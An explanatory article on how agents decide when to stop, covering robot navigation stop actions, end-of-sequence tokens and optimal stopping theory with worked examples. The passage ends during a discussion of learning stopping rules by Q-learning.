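# How AI agents before language models learned when to stop, and what carries over to language-model agents

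## What does it mean for an agent to stop?

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that acts in steps, receiving an observation and choosing an action at each one. Robots that find their way through buildings and programs that learn to play video games are both agents. Today the word also covers language-model agents, in which a language model acts repeatedly through tools or in an environment to carry out a task. Any agent with a task to finish must decide when to stop, as well as how to do the task. Before language-model agents existed, researchers studied that decision in four fields, mostly under different names: robot navigation, neural models that generate sequences such as sentences, reinforcement learning with sub-tasks, and optimal stopping, a branch of probability theory.

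### A robot on its way to the kitchen

Suppose someone tells a household robot to go to the kitchen and wait there. The robot stands in a hallway, eight moves away. At each step it can go forward, turn left, turn right or stop.

The *state* is everything about the situation that matters for what comes next, including where the robot stands, which way it faces, and where the walls and doors are. The robot seldom knows all of this. It has a camera image, and an image of a door could come from many places in the house. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024), a book-length overview of the field, calls this difficulty perceptual aliasing. The *policy* is the rule that turns what the robot has observed into its next action, or into a probability for each action. An *episode* is one whole attempt, from the hallway to the end.

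The *reward* is a number the agent receives after each step. The designer might set it to 1 for stopping in the kitchen and 0 for everything else. The agent tries to maximize the sum of its rewards, usually with a *discount* factor γ between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards, so the sum becomes r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. In Murphy's worked example, where γ is 0.99, a final reward of 1 is discounted to 0.86 if the agent takes 15 steps to reach it and to 0.84 if it takes 17. The *value* of a state is the discounted sum the agent can expect from there onwards under a given policy, so it is higher at the kitchen door than in the attic.

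With γ at 0.99, one more step reduces the robot's reward by about one per cent, while stopping in the wrong room forfeits all of it, so a robot that is unsure does better to look around again. A lower γ favours stopping sooner. Murphy also interprets the discount as a probability of 1 − γ that the interaction ends at the next step. At 0.99, the interaction would last roughly a hundred steps on average. Under this interpretation, a discounted objective already includes an ending that the agent doesn't control.

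### Three ways an episode can end

Strictly speaking, episodes never end in the mathematics of reinforcement learning. By the usual convention, described in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017), an episode is over once something has sent the agent into an absorbing state, which leads only to itself and yields zero reward forever.

The environment can decide when the agent has finished. For example, a simulator checks a robot's position after every move and declares success once the robot is in the kitchen. But a robot that wanders at random and happens to cross the kitchen also passes. *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents* (Anderson, Chang and colleagues, 2018), the recommendations of a working group on research methods, advises against this protocol because an agent "must not merely stumble upon the goal".

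An episode can also end because time runs out. A *step budget* is the maximum number of steps an agent can take before the environment ends the episode. In *Success Weighted by Completion Time* (2021), a study of robots that navigate to a point specified by coordinates, the budget is 500 steps, and an agent that has not stopped by then has failed. Gymnasium, a widely used software interface between learning algorithms and simulated environments, has separate signals for the two kinds of ending. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) calls an ending *termination* when it depends on the state and *truncation* when time has run out. The learning algorithm sets the value of what follows a termination to zero, because there is nothing more to gain. After a truncation, it uses its estimate of what the last state was still worth, because the agent could have carried on. The paper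 gives the example of a race over a fixed number of laps. If the finish counts as a termination, a car loses nothing by driving in a way that would make it crash just past the line. If the finish counts as a truncation, the car learns to drive more safely and more slowly, as though the race went on.

A budget that the agent cannot observe causes a different problem. Pardo and colleagues built a toy problem with two places, A and B. The agent starts in A, where it can stay for a reward of 0 or jump to B for a reward of 1. B is a trap where each further step gives a reward of -1. The best plan is to jump on the last step, but an agent that cannot observe the remaining time cannot learn this plan. If the episode lasts more than one step, the best it can do is stay in A. The kitchen robot has a similar problem. If the penalty for a wrong stop is no greater than the penalty for running out of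 time, the robot should stop wherever it is on its last step, because there is a small chance that it is in the kitchen. It can do this only if its inputs include the step count.

Lastly, the agent can end the episode. A *stop action* is an action the agent chooses that ends the episode and submits the current state for scoring. It leads to the absorbing state from any other state, and the reward depends on where the agent chose it. The 2018 working group asked for a dedicated stop action, which they named DONE. If the agent never produces it, the episode fails, however close the agent came. *Vision-and-Language Navigation* (Anderson, Wu and colleagues, 2017) had already built the same requirement into Room-to-Room, a benchmark in which an agent follows written directions through photographs of real buildings. Many of the directions end with "wait" or "stop", and the agent has to turn that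 word into the stop action. The paper acknowledged that some then-recent work on navigation by vision alone did not train agents to stop.

An agent can choose to stop without having succeeded. In *F2A-ObjectNav* (2026), a system that searches for objects, a stop counts as a success only if the correct object is visible and within one metre of the camera when the agent stops.

Of the three endings, only this one tests whether the agent stops in the kitchen and keeps going elsewhere. An agent could pass this test without knowing that it has finished. If most of its training routes were eight moves long, it could score well in those houses by always stopping after the eighth move, without having learned anything about kitchens. The problem would show up only in houses with longer hallways.

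Gymnasium signals termination both when the environment detects success and when the agent chooses to stop, so its two signals do not isolate the agent's choice. Treating the two endings alike is correct for computing values, since nothing follows either one, but a study of how agents stop most needs to tell them apart.

### Four forms of the decision

The four fields placed the decision to stop in different parts of their systems. In the table, a *token* is one unit of a model's output, such as a word or part of a word. A *sub-policy* is a policy for part of a task, such as getting through a door.

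| Form | What ends | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| A stop action among other actions (navigation) | The episode | The evaluator scores the state in which the agent stopped |
| An end-of-sequence (EOS) token among other tokens (sequence models) | The output sequence | The reader, or the next program, receives the sequence as it stands |
| A termination function attached to a sub-policy (reinforcement learning with sub-tasks) | The sub-policy, while the task goes on | A higher-level policy takes back control and picks the next sub-policy |
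| A stopping rule that compares two values (optimal stopping) | The waiting or observing | The decision-maker collects the payoff available at that moment |

The first two rows can describe the same mechanism. At each step, a sequence model gives every possible token a score, including the EOS token. *Halting in Recurrent Sequence Models* (Dräger, 2026), a study of small networks that copy a sequence a set number of times, defines a margin as the score of EOS minus the highest score of any other token. The network stops once this margin is positive. Training usually treats EOS like any other token, with no special term in its favour. The first Room-to-Room agent worked in the same way. Its network chose among six outputs (left, right, up, down, forward and stop) and, at test time, took the most likely one.

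In this design, stopping competes with every other action, so an agent can stop because the alternatives score badly, even with little evidence that the task is complete. A robot at a dead end may stop there because no direction looks promising. It may also keep going when it is in the middle of the kitchen, because the doorway on the far side scores slightly higher than stopping. Dräger mentions the other common design, a separate yes-or-no output that signals completion. This separates deciding whether the task is finished from choosing the next action, so it resembles the table's third row.

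For each state, the termination function in that third row gives the probability that the running sub-policy ends there. A sub-policy, together with its termination function and the states where it may start, is called an *option*. The kitchen robot might have one option for leaving the hallway and another for crossing the dining room, so it is still on its way when the first one ends.

The last row is about how the agent decides whether to stop, while the others are about where in the system that decision is made. A stopping rule determines whether to stop now, based on what the agent has observed so far. In optimal stopping theory, a good rule stops when the *stopping value*, the expected payoff of ending now, is at least as high as the *continuation value*, the expected payoff of taking at least one more step and choosing well afterwards. This standard applies to a navigation agent or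 a sequence model even if it never computes either value.

### Stopping too early and failing to stop

Suppose the robot's route leads through a dining room that has a refrigerator, and the robot stops beside the refrigerator. This is a *premature stop*, in which the agent stops before it has reached any state where stopping would succeed. On another day, the robot walks through the kitchen and out the other side. This is a *missed stop*, in which the agent reaches a state where stopping would succeed but does not stop there.

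Some cases are less obvious. Under the rule that Anderson and colleagues proposed in 2018 for goals such as "kitchen", an episode succeeds if the robot's centre of mass is inside the room when it stops. The robot could therefore stop successfully one pace past the threshold, and every further pace it takes inside the kitchen is strictly a miss. This does no harm if the robot stops by the kitchen window two steps later. The episode fails if the robot leaves and never returns, whether it then stops in the pantry or walks until its budget runs out. The stop in the pantry is in the wrong place but is not premature, because the robot had already passed through the kitchen. A robot that circles the upper floor until time runs out has neither missed a chance to stop nor stopped too early. It never found the kitchen, so a better stopping decision would not have helped.

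### Learning to stop from examples and from reward

Researchers have trained stopping by two general methods. In *imitation learning*, the agent receives no reward for the task. Instead, according to the survey *Recent Advances in Imitation Learning from Observation* (2019), it learns a policy that behaves similarly to an expert's demonstrations, which are conventionally sequences of states and actions. The simplest version, behavioural cloning, treats each step as a labelled example that pairs a state with the action the expert took. A demonstration for the kitchen robot would contain eight moves and one stop. However, a learner's small errors take it to states that no demonstration covers, and *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning for robots, concludes that a low error on the demonstrations does not guarantee success in execution. This matters for stopping because a robot trained only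 on perfect routes has no example of what to do two steps past the goal.

In an early test of a remedy on Room-to-Room, Anderson and colleagues trained one agent by "teacher-forcing", where each training step follows the correct route, and another by "student-forcing", where the agent follows its own sampled choices and the training label is always the next move on the shortest path from its current position. Under student-forcing, an agent that has overshot is therefore trained to go back. In buildings familiar from training, student-forcing raised the share of successful episodes from 27.1% to 38.6%. In new buildings the gain was only about two points, from 19.6% to 21.8%. These figures measure success on the whole task, so we can't tell from them how much of the gain came from better stopping.

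In *reinforcement learning* the agent tries actions, collects rewards, and shifts its policy towards the actions that led to more reward. It doesn't need to be shown where to stop, but it has to stop successfully by chance before it can learn from that success. This is unlikely, because an agent acting at random tends to stop, and so end the episode, before it reaches the goal. A kitchen robot that starts by choosing among its four actions at random has only a one-in-ten chance of getting through eight steps without stopping, and most of those eight-step walks do not lead to the kitchen. *Communicative Learning with Natural Gestures for Embodied Navigation Agents with Human-in-the-Scene* (2021), a study of agents that search for objects, addresses this by letting the episode continue after a wrong stop during training. The agent could stop as many times as it liked within a budget of 100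 steps. The evaluation measured success with a maximum of one, two or three stops.

### An action that comes once

That allowance is unusual, because in most of these settings the agent can stop only once per episode and cannot undo it. A robot that turns left by mistake can turn back to the right in a few extra steps, but if it stops in the dining room, the evaluator scores that as its final location. An EOS token likewise ends the output, leaving any errors in place. The termination function is the main exception among the four forms, since the higher-level policy can start the same sub-policy again.

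An agent stops only once, but at every step before that it has to decide not to stop, and any of those decisions can be wrong. A robot that wrongly stops with a probability of 2% at each step will get through a 50-step route without a premature stop only 36% of the time (0.98^50). An error rate that would hardly matter for turning left would therefore end most 50-step routes early, and the problem gets worse as tasks get longer. A missed stop is easier to recover from, at least in principle, because a robot with steps left can turn round and walk back into the kitchen, but it has to recognise that the room it just left is the one it was looking for.

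## When is it best to stop?

Optimal stopping theory answers this question for decision-makers who know the odds they face. Thomas Ferguson's textbook *Optimal Stopping and Applications* defines a stopping problem by a sequence of random observations, whose joint distribution the decision-maker knows, and a payoff for stopping after each one. After each observation, the decision-maker either stops and takes the current payoff or continues to the next observation. The problem must also specify a payoff for never stopping. For a navigation agent with a step budget, this would be the score for running out of steps.

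The rule is to stop once the stopping value is at least the continuation value. Applying it requires the later continuation values, because good choices later on depend on them. Backward induction starts at the end and works backward, so those values are already known at each step.

### Working back from the last offer

Suppose a seller will receive three offers for a house, one a day, each equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The seller must accept or refuse each offer when it arrives, cannot go back to a refused offer, and must take the third after refusing the first two.

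On the third day the seller must take whatever is offered, which is 0.5 on average, so the seller should accept a second offer of 0.5 or more. Half of all second offers are that high, and those average 0.75. In the other half of cases, the seller refuses and expects 0.5 from the third offer. Before the second offer arrives, the seller can expect the average of 0.75 and 0.5, which is 0.625, and so should accept a first offer of at least 0.625. The chance of a first offer that high is 0.375, and such offers average 0.8125, so the value of the whole problem is 0.375 × 0.8125 + 0.625 × 0.625, or about 0.695.

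In general, let gₙ be the payoff for stopping at step n and Vₙ the best the decision-maker can expect at that step, given everything observed so far. Then

Vₙ = max(gₙ, E[Vₙ₊₁]),

where E stands for the expected value. At the last step N, V_N is simply g_N. To see why no other rule does better, suppose that no rule can earn more than Vₙ₊₁ from step n+1 onwards. At step n, stopping earns gₙ and continuing earns at most E[Vₙ₊₁], so no rule can earn more than the larger of the two. The supposition holds at the last step, where there is no choice, and the argument carries it back one step at a time to the first.

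A seller who always took the first offer would average 0.5, and one who could see all three in advance would average 0.75, so the rule gets about 93% of what perfect foresight would. As the number of offers, n, grows, the averages for the rule and for perfect foresight both approach 1, but the rule falls short by about 2/n and perfect foresight by about 1/n. *Optimal Stopping for the Uniform Distribution* (2026) gives the limit for the rule in an equivalent form.

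The thresholds fall as the deadline approaches, so a seller who lost count of the days could not follow this rule. Pardo and colleagues' agent had the same problem because it could not observe how much time it had left.

Earlier observations can also change the odds of later ones. The oldest stopping problem, according to the same 2026 paper, is Cayley's lottery, in which a player draws tickets from an urn without putting them back. If the tickets are worth 1, 2, 3 and 4 and the player has two draws, a player who first draws the 2 should draw again, because the remaining tickets average 2.67, but one who first draws the 3 should stop, because the rest average 2.33.

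When the whole history matters, backward induction needs a value for every possible history. *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems*, a later chapter of Ferguson's textbook, points out that 20 observations with ten possible values each already produce too many histories for a computer to tabulate. The method is practical when a few numbers summarize the past. For the house seller, the current offer and the number of days left are enough. When no short summary exists, one can approximate the rule. *Deep optimal stopping* (Becker, Cheridito and Jentzen, 2018) does this by training neural networks on simulated histories.

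### A price on looking further

Now remove the deadline and charge the seller a fee c for each offer, such as the cost of living in the meantime. Refusing an offer puts the seller back at the start, with the same prospects as before, so the threshold no longer changes from day to day. Call it z. It equals what the seller can expect, after fees, from searching afresh: z = E[max(X, z)] − c, where X is the next offer. Rearranged, this becomes

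E[max(X − z, 0)] = c.

The left side is the average amount by which the next offer exceeds z, counting zero when it doesn't. At the threshold, this average gain equals the cost of one more look.

*Applications. Markov Models*, another chapter of the textbook, derives the threshold for offers spread evenly between 0 and 1. The left side is then (1 − z)²/2, so z = 1 − √(2c). With a fee of 0.02, the threshold is 0.8. One offer in five is that good, so the seller sees five offers on average and pays 0.10 in fees. The accepted offer averages 0.9, which leaves 0.8 after fees, the same as the threshold.

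A lower fee makes the seller hold out for a better offer. A fee of 0.005 raises the threshold to 0.9 and the average search to ten offers, while a fee of 0.0002 raises them to 0.98 and fifty. As the fee approaches zero, the threshold approaches 1. With no fee, the seller would accept only an offer of exactly 1, which has probability zero, so the search would never end. An agent would also never stop if it were scored only on its final result and could always improve it a little without penalty. It needs a deadline or some penalty for continuing before stopping makes sense.

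Discounting can have the same effect as the fee. If each extra draw is free but multiplies the eventual payoff by 0.99, the threshold z satisfies z = 0.99 × (1 + z²)/2. This gives a threshold of about 0.87, and the search takes between seven and eight offers on average.

With a constant fee and no deadline, the seller gains nothing from being able to return to old offers, because the threshold never drops and an offer that was too low stays too low. But in the three-offer problem, a seller who could go back would wait for all three offers and take the best, which would average 0.75.

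### Opening boxes in the right order

In the problems so far, every offer comes from the same source. Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, solved the problem of a searcher who must also decide where to look next. The searcher, Pandora, faces closed boxes, each containing a reward. Each box has its own known reward distribution, its own opening cost and possibly a delay. The rewards are independent. When Pandora stops, she keeps the best reward she has found.

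Weitzman assigned each box a *reservation price*, the sure reward that would leave Pandora indifferent between stopping with it and opening that one box before stopping. If there is no delay, the price solves the house seller's equation, with the box's own reward and cost in place of X and c. Pandora should open the boxes in descending order of price and stop once her best reward so far exceeds the price of every box still closed.

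It can be best to start with the option that is worth less on its own. In Weitzman's example, a research department can develop two technologies for the same product. Alpha costs 15 to develop, takes one period, and saves either 100 or 55 with equal probability. Omega costs 20, takes two periods, and saves 240 with probability 0.2 and otherwise nothing. At an interest rate of 10% per period, alpha alone is worth 55.5 and omega alone 19.7. But the best plan that begins with alpha is worth 55.9, and the best plan that begins with omega is worth 56.3. The reservation prices are about 58 for omega and 56 for alpha. If omega succeeds, the department doesn't need to develop alpha, and if omega fails, it still can. For the same reason, a box's reservation price depends on the chance of a reward good enough to end the search, and not on how far its other rewards fall below that price.

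If all the boxes might contain the same prize, and there is no delay, the rule reduces to opening the box with the highest probability of success per unit of cost. Suppose a robot is looking for a set of keys. The bedroom has a 30% chance of holding them and takes ten steps to check, while the hall table has a 10% chance and takes two. The robot should check the hall table first, because it has a 5% chance per step and the bedroom has 3%. This assumes that the number of steps to each place is fixed, but in a real house it depends on where the robot is standing.

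Weitzman warned that the rule depends heavily on its assumptions. If one box's contents reveal something about another's, or Pandora can open only some of the boxes, the order may be wrong. In *Whether or not to open Pandora's box*, Doval (2017) found that both the order and the stopping rule can change if Pandora may take a box without opening it. The special case of identical boxes is more robust, and *Optimal Stopping vs Best-Of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi, 2025) applies it to repeated sampling from a language model.

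### Picking the best from ranks alone

The house seller and Pandora both know what a good offer looks like, but the decision-maker in the secretary problem doesn't. An employer interviews a known number of candidates in random order, at no cost, and must hire or reject each one on the spot. The employer learns only how each candidate ranks against those already seen, and succeeds only by hiring the best of all the candidates. The problem appeared in Martin Gardner's column in *Scientific American* in February 1960, and *Who Solved the Secretary Problem?* (Ferguson, 1989) describes how it grew into a field of its own.

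Only a candidate who is the best so far is worth hiring. If the t-th of n candidates is the best so far, they are the best overall with probability t/n. As the interviews go on, the value of stopping therefore rises, and the chance that someone better is still to come falls. The best rule is therefore to reject everyone in a first batch and then hire the next candidate who is better than everyone before.

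*Monotone Stopping Rule Problems* gives an exact way to find the size of that batch. The i-th candidate is the best so far with probability 1/i, or odds of 1/(i − 1). The employer should hire a best-so-far candidate once the odds for all later candidates add up to 1 or less. With ten candidates, the odds for the fifth to the tenth add up to 1/4 + 1/5 + 1/6 + 1/7 + 1/8 + 1/9, or 0.996, so the employer should reject the first three and then hire the next one who is the best so far. This finds the best candidate 39.9% of the time.

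For a large number of candidates, the sum of the odds is close to the natural logarithm of n/t, which drops to 1 when t/n is 1/e, about 37%. The chance of success is also 1/e. Petruccelli (1980), in *On a Best Choice Problem with Partial Information*, compares this with about 58% for an employer who sees a numerical score for each candidate and knows the distribution of the scores. This extra information therefore raises the chance of success by about 21 percentage points.

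The rule is optimal, but it still fails most of the time. With many candidates, the best one is in the rejected batch in about 37% of cases, which is a missed stop. The employer stops prematurely in about another 26%, hiring someone before the best candidate arrives. So an agent that makes both kinds of error may already be deciding as well as its information allows. Finding out whether its stopping could improve requires comparing it with the best rule that uses only what the agent observes, not with perfect foresight.

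People may stop earlier than is optimal in theory, though the evidence here is second-hand. *lecture 2* (2014), a lecturer's blog post, repeats a statement from Wikipedia that people in behavioural studies tend to stop too soon. Even if they do, they may not be reasoning badly. The secretary problem leaves out the time and effort that real interviews take, and anyone who takes these into account has a reason to settle earlier.

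### Stopping when the evidence is strong enough

In the problems above, the decision-maker sees what each option is worth, or at least how it ranks. A robot in a doorway, by contrast, doesn't know whether the room is the kitchen. It can keep looking, but it has to decide how sure to be before it stops. Abraham Wald's *sequential probability ratio test*, published in 1945, addresses this problem, and Ferguson's textbook traces the whole theory of optimal stopping back to it.

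The test compares two hypotheses, such as "this is the kitchen" and "this is some other room". After each observation it computes the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of everything observed so far under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the second. It stops and accepts the first hypothesis if the ratio reaches an upper limit A, stops and accepts the second if the ratio falls to a lower limit B, and otherwise takes another observation.

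The limits depend on the acceptable error rates. If the upper limit is A, every sequence of observations that reaches it is at least A times as probable in a kitchen as elsewhere. Suppose the robot should recognize a real kitchen 95% of the time and mistake another room for one 5% of the time. Then 0.95 must be at least A × 0.05, which gives an upper limit of 19. By the same argument, the lower limit is 1/19. If mistaking another room for a kitchen is the more serious error and its rate should be only 1%, the upper limit rises to 0.95/0.01, or 95, while the lower limit hardly changes.

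Suppose the robot has a refrigerator detector that fires on 80% of looks in a kitchen and on 20% of looks elsewhere. Each firing multiplies the ratio by 4, and each silence divides it by 4. Two more firings than silences give a ratio of 16, which is below the limit of 19, so the robot needs three more, which give 64. Because 64 overshoots the limit, the actual error rate is about 1.5% rather than 5%. The robot needs just under five looks on average, whereas taking a fixed number of looks and going by the majority would require eleven for the same accuracy. The saving comes from the easy cases, where the first three looks agree and the robot can stop.

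This arithmetic assumes that the looks are independent. If the robot stands still and takes five nearly identical pictures, it has little more evidence than from one picture, but the ratio grows as though it had five times as much. The robot then stops with far too much confidence.

Wald's limits depend on error rates chosen in advance. *Applications. Markov Models* instead assigns a loss to each kind of mistake and to each observation, sets a prior probability for each hypothesis, and looks for the stopping rule with the lowest expected total loss. The best choice at any moment depends only on the current probability that the first hypothesis is true. The robot should stop when this probability is close enough to 0 or 1 and keep observing otherwise.

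Both versions assume that the truth stays fixed during the test. But a robot that walks while it looks may start in the hallway and end up in the kitchen. *Optimal Stopping and Applications* describes a problem closer to the robot's, which Shiryaev posed in 1963. The distribution of the observations changes at some unknown moment, and the decision-maker wants to raise an alarm soon afterwards. An alarm before the change carries a fixed penalty, and an alarm after it carries a penalty of one unit for every step of delay. For the robot, an early alarm means stopping before it reaches the kitchen, and delay means walking on once it is inside.

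### What each rule assumes

| Problem | What the decision-maker knows | Returning to an earlier option | Cost of continuing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three offers | The distribution and number of offers | Impossible | None, but there is a deadline |
| Search with a fee | The distribution of offers | Makes no difference | The same fee for each offer |
| Pandora's boxes | Each box's distribution, cost and delay | Free | The next box's cost and delay |
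| Secretary problem | The number of candidates, and that their order is random | Impossible | None, but the best candidate may already be gone |
| Wald's test | How likely each observation is under either hypothesis | Does not arise, because evidence accumulates | None stated, since the error rates fix how long to look |

A navigation agent fits none of these rows exactly. It can return to a room it has left, but every step back adds to the length of its path. It rarely has any of the distributions, and in an unfamiliar building it can't determine how many better places are still ahead.

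### When looking one step ahead is enough

Working out the full continuation value is often too hard, so a common shortcut is to compare stopping now with taking exactly one more step and then stopping. *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems* calls this the one-stage look-ahead rule, or the myopic rule. If taking the extra step is better, continuing is always right, because at least that plan beats stopping now. But stopping when the extra step is not better can be a mistake, because a longer plan might have beaten stopping.

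The simplest case where the myopic rule fails involves no randomness. The payoff for stopping is 1 now, 0 after one step and 2 after two steps. An agent following the rule compares 1 with 0 and stops, although waiting two steps would have doubled its payoff. A robot faces the same pattern of payoffs when it has to cross an unpromising corridor to reach the kitchen.

The house seller who pays 0.02 per offer and can't go back to earlier offers is a less artificial case. Seeing one more offer and having to accept it is worth 0.5 − 0.02, so the myopic rule accepts anything above 0.48, although the best threshold is 0.8. A seller using the myopic rule sees about two offers on average and earns about 0.70 after fees, compared with 0.80 under the best rule. The myopic rule does worse because it is calculated as if the seller had to accept the next offer.

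If the seller can go back to old offers, the myopic rule is optimal. A poor next offer then does no harm, so the rule is right to compare the fee with the average improvement on the best offer so far. That best offer can only rise, so once another look is not worth the fee, it never will be again. Chow and Robbins called a problem *monotone* if, once the myopic rule's condition for stopping is met, it stays met whatever happens next. If a monotone problem also has a last step, the myopic rule is optimal. At the second-to-last step, only one step remains, so looking one step ahead is enough. The same reasoning then applies to each earlier step, because if the condition is met there, it will also be met at the next step, and there is nothing to gain from waiting beyond that.

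The textbook's burglar problem is another monotone case. Each burglary succeeds with probability β and brings in μ on average, but a burglar who gets caught loses everything. Under the myopic rule, the burglar retires once the total reaches βμ/(1 − β), which is nine average hauls if β is 0.9. The total never falls while the burglar is free, so once it reaches that threshold it stays at or above it, and the rule is optimal.

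Proofreading can be monotone too, and the best rule for it may ignore what the proofreader finds. Suppose that the number of misprints in a manuscript follows a Poisson distribution with mean 100, and that each reading catches each remaining misprint with probability one half. Suppose also that doing another reading is as bad as leaving five misprints in place. The first reading should catch about 50 misprints, the second 25, and so on. A fifth would catch only about three, so the proofreader should stop after four. A fixed number of steps would be a poor rule for a robot in houses of different sizes, but it is optimal here because, under these assumptions, the number of misprints already found is independent of the number that remain.

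If a problem isn't monotone, an obvious fix is to follow the myopic rule until it calls for stopping, then look two or three steps ahead. This helps, but it can still lead to stopping too early when the benefit of continuing takes many steps to appear. In one of Ferguson's examples, a statistician estimates the average of a random count and pays a very small fee for each observation. A statistician who looks only one or two steps ahead would take no observations. But taking one observation, and then either stopping or continuing to the forty-first, is better than stopping at once.

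## How can a stopping rule be learned from experience?

The seller in the three-offer problem had to know the odds to work out the thresholds. Suppose instead that the seller doesn't know them but has records of a thousand similar sales, each listing three offers. The third offers average about 0.5, so the seller should accept a second offer above that. The seller can then use the records to calculate what this rule would have earned from the second day onwards in each sale. These amounts average about 0.625, which becomes the threshold for the first offer. This is still backward induction, but with averages over past cases in place of exact expected values.

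One average per day is enough here because the offers are independent. In most problems, the value of waiting also depends on the current state. The standard example is the American option, a contract that lets its holder buy or sell a share at a fixed price at any time up to a deadline. The holder stops by exercising the option. If the contract allows a sale at 100 while the share trades at 90, exercising pays 10. Whether waiting is worth more depends on the share price and the time left. Much of the research on learning stopping rules therefore comes from finance. Most of it uses the Bermudan version, which the holder can exercise only on set dates.

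### Fitting a curve to the value of waiting

Longstaff and Schwartz (2001), in *Valuing American Options by Simulation*, estimate the continuation value by least squares, the usual way of fitting a curve to scattered points. They simulate many price paths and record the option's payoff on the last date of each. One date earlier, they pair each path's current share price with its later payoff and fit a curve to these points. The curve estimates the value of waiting at any share price. Where exercising pays at least as much as the curve predicts, they stop the path and record the payoff for exercising. Elsewhere they keep the later payoff. They then move back another date and repeat.

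Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (2001), in *Regression Methods for Pricing Complex American-Style Options*, carry a different number back. Write gₙ for the payoff of stopping at date n, Cₙ for the curve's estimate of the continuation value, and Yₙ for the number the procedure records. Leaving out discounting, the two versions are:

- Longstaff and Schwartz: Yₙ = gₙ if gₙ ≥ Cₙ, and otherwise Yₙ₊₁
- Tsitsiklis and Van Roy: Yₙ = max(gₙ, Cₙ)

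The second version tends to overestimate. Suppose stopping and waiting are both worth exactly 1, and the curve is wrong by 0.2, too high as often as too low. The maximum is 1.2 when the curve is too high and 1 when it is too low, because stopping is still worth 1. The average is therefore 1.1, although no rule could earn more than 1. At the previous date the procedure fits its curve to this 1.1, and another error of the same size raises the average to 1.15, then to 1.175 at the date before that. In the first version the curve only determines whether a path stops, so in this example the recorded payoff still averages 1. *Leave-One-Out Least Square Monte Carlo Algorithm for Pricing American Options* (Woo, Liu and Choi, 2018) cites three studies that found a significantly higher bias in the second version, including Stentoft's *Value function approximation or stopping time approximation*.

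A method can overestimate the price and still learn a good stopping rule, because an overestimate changes the decision only where stopping and waiting are worth nearly the same. *Solving optimal stopping problems with Deep Q-learning* (Ery and Michel, 2021) cites an experiment from *Learning Exercise Policies for American Options* (Li, Szepesvari and Schuurmans, 2009) in which a method of the second kind earned higher payoffs than Longstaff and Schwartz's.

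Longstaff and Schwartz's version can overestimate for another reason. If the same paths both fit the curve and measure the payoff, the rule tends to continue where the future happened to turn out well. Woo and colleagues call this look-ahead bias. In the extreme case, a curve flexible enough to memorize every sale record would let the house seller pick the best of three offers each time. The rule would seem to earn 0.75, when the best possible rule earns 0.695 on new sales. Woo and colleagues show that the bias shrinks in proportion to the ratio of fitted coefficients to paths. The standard remedy is to measure the payoff on fresh paths, which doubles the simulation work. Woo and colleagues instead predict each path's continuation value from a curve fitted to all the other paths, which takes almost no extra computation.

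Tsitsiklis and Van Roy found a more serious danger, which is that the error can grow exponentially with the number of dates if the designer arbitrarily chooses the states at which to fit the curve. Their example is an option to sell a share at a price of 1. The "curve" is the payoff for exercising times a multiplier, and the procedure fits the multiplier at a single share price.

Suppose that single price is 0.99, where exercising pays 0.01, and the share rises or falls by half between dates. After a fall, exercising pays 0.505, so waiting is worth about 0.25, or 25 times the payoff for exercising now. The procedure then applies the multiplier of 25 at every price. One date earlier, the multiplier is about 640, and the procedure values the option in the hundreds, even though it can never pay more than 1. If the states come from simulated price paths instead, the error stays bounded however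 many dates there are. Li and colleagues also found that sampling states this way was crucial.

### A network for each date

A curve needs a designer to choose its shape, and the number of terms grows quickly when the payoff depends on many shares. Becker and colleagues avoid both problems by training neural networks to make the stopping decision directly. On the last date there is no choice, so the rule always stops. On the date before, a network takes in the state and outputs a probability of stopping, F. For each simulated path, training credits the network with

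F × (payoff for stopping now) + (1 − F) × (payoff the path earns later).

The later payoff is known because the decisions for all later dates are already set. Training adjusts the network to raise the average credit over many paths. The finished rule stops if F is at least one half and continues otherwise. The method then moves back one date and trains a new network.

During training, the stopping rule outputs a probability of stopping, F, because a yes-or-no output has no gradient for the optimizer to follow. After training, the rule can simply stop whenever F is above one half, with little loss in reward. The expected reward is linear in F, so it is highest at F = 1 when stopping is worth more and at F = 0 when continuing is worth more. *Randomized optimal stopping algorithms and their convergence analysis* (2020) notes that, in general, the stopping problem has the same solution whether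 or not random stopping is allowed.

Becker and colleagues also prove that errors at different dates at most add up, rather than multiplying from date to date as in Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's example. If the rule for the later dates falls short of the best possible rule, making the right decision at the current date keeps the shortfall from growing.

One of their benchmarks is an option on five shares that all start at 100. It pays the amount by which the most expensive share exceeds 100, and the holder can exercise it on any of ten evenly spaced dates over three years, including the first day. The learned rule earned an average of 26.156 over about four million fresh paths, which is a lower bound on the value of the best rule. The upper bound comes from a hypothetical holder who sees the whole path in advance but pays a charge for that foresight. The charge averages zero for anyone who doesn't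 look ahead, so the holder with foresight must do at least as well as the best ordinary rule. This bound was 26.162, about 0.02% higher. The gap is smaller than the sampling error, and the 95% confidence interval for the true value runs from 26.138 to 26.174. With 500 shares, the bounds were 116.235 and 116.616, a gap of about 0.3%.

Training on the five-share option used about 25 million simulated paths, but training and computing the lower bound together took only 28 seconds. Training worked better when the network also received the current payoff as an input, even though the share prices already determine that payoff.

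In *Optimal Stopping via Randomized Neural Networks*, Herrera, Krach and colleagues (2021) return to estimating the continuation value. They set the inner layers of a network at random and fit only the last layer, so an ordinary regression finds the best fit exactly. One of their methods uses a single function that takes the date as an input, instead of a separate function for each date. For problems where the whole history matters, they use a recurrent network, which carries forward a summary of earlier observations.

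### Learning from single steps

The methods so far sweep backwards through complete paths. Q-learning, a general method of reinforcement learning, can learn from one step at a time. It estimates a value Q(s, a) for taking action a in state s and choosing well afterwards. In a stopping problem with no reward before the stop, there are two such values:

Q(s, stop) = g(s)

Q(s, continue) = E[max(Q(s′, stop), Q(s′, continue))],

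where s′ is the next state, again without discounting. After each step, the algorithm moves its estimate for continuing towards the larger of the two values at the next state. This brings back the upward bias of a maximum over noisy estimates. In option pricing the payoff for stopping is known exactly, so the bias falls on continuing and tends to make the rule wait too long. A common correction, double Q-learning, uses one network to pick the better action and another to supply its value.

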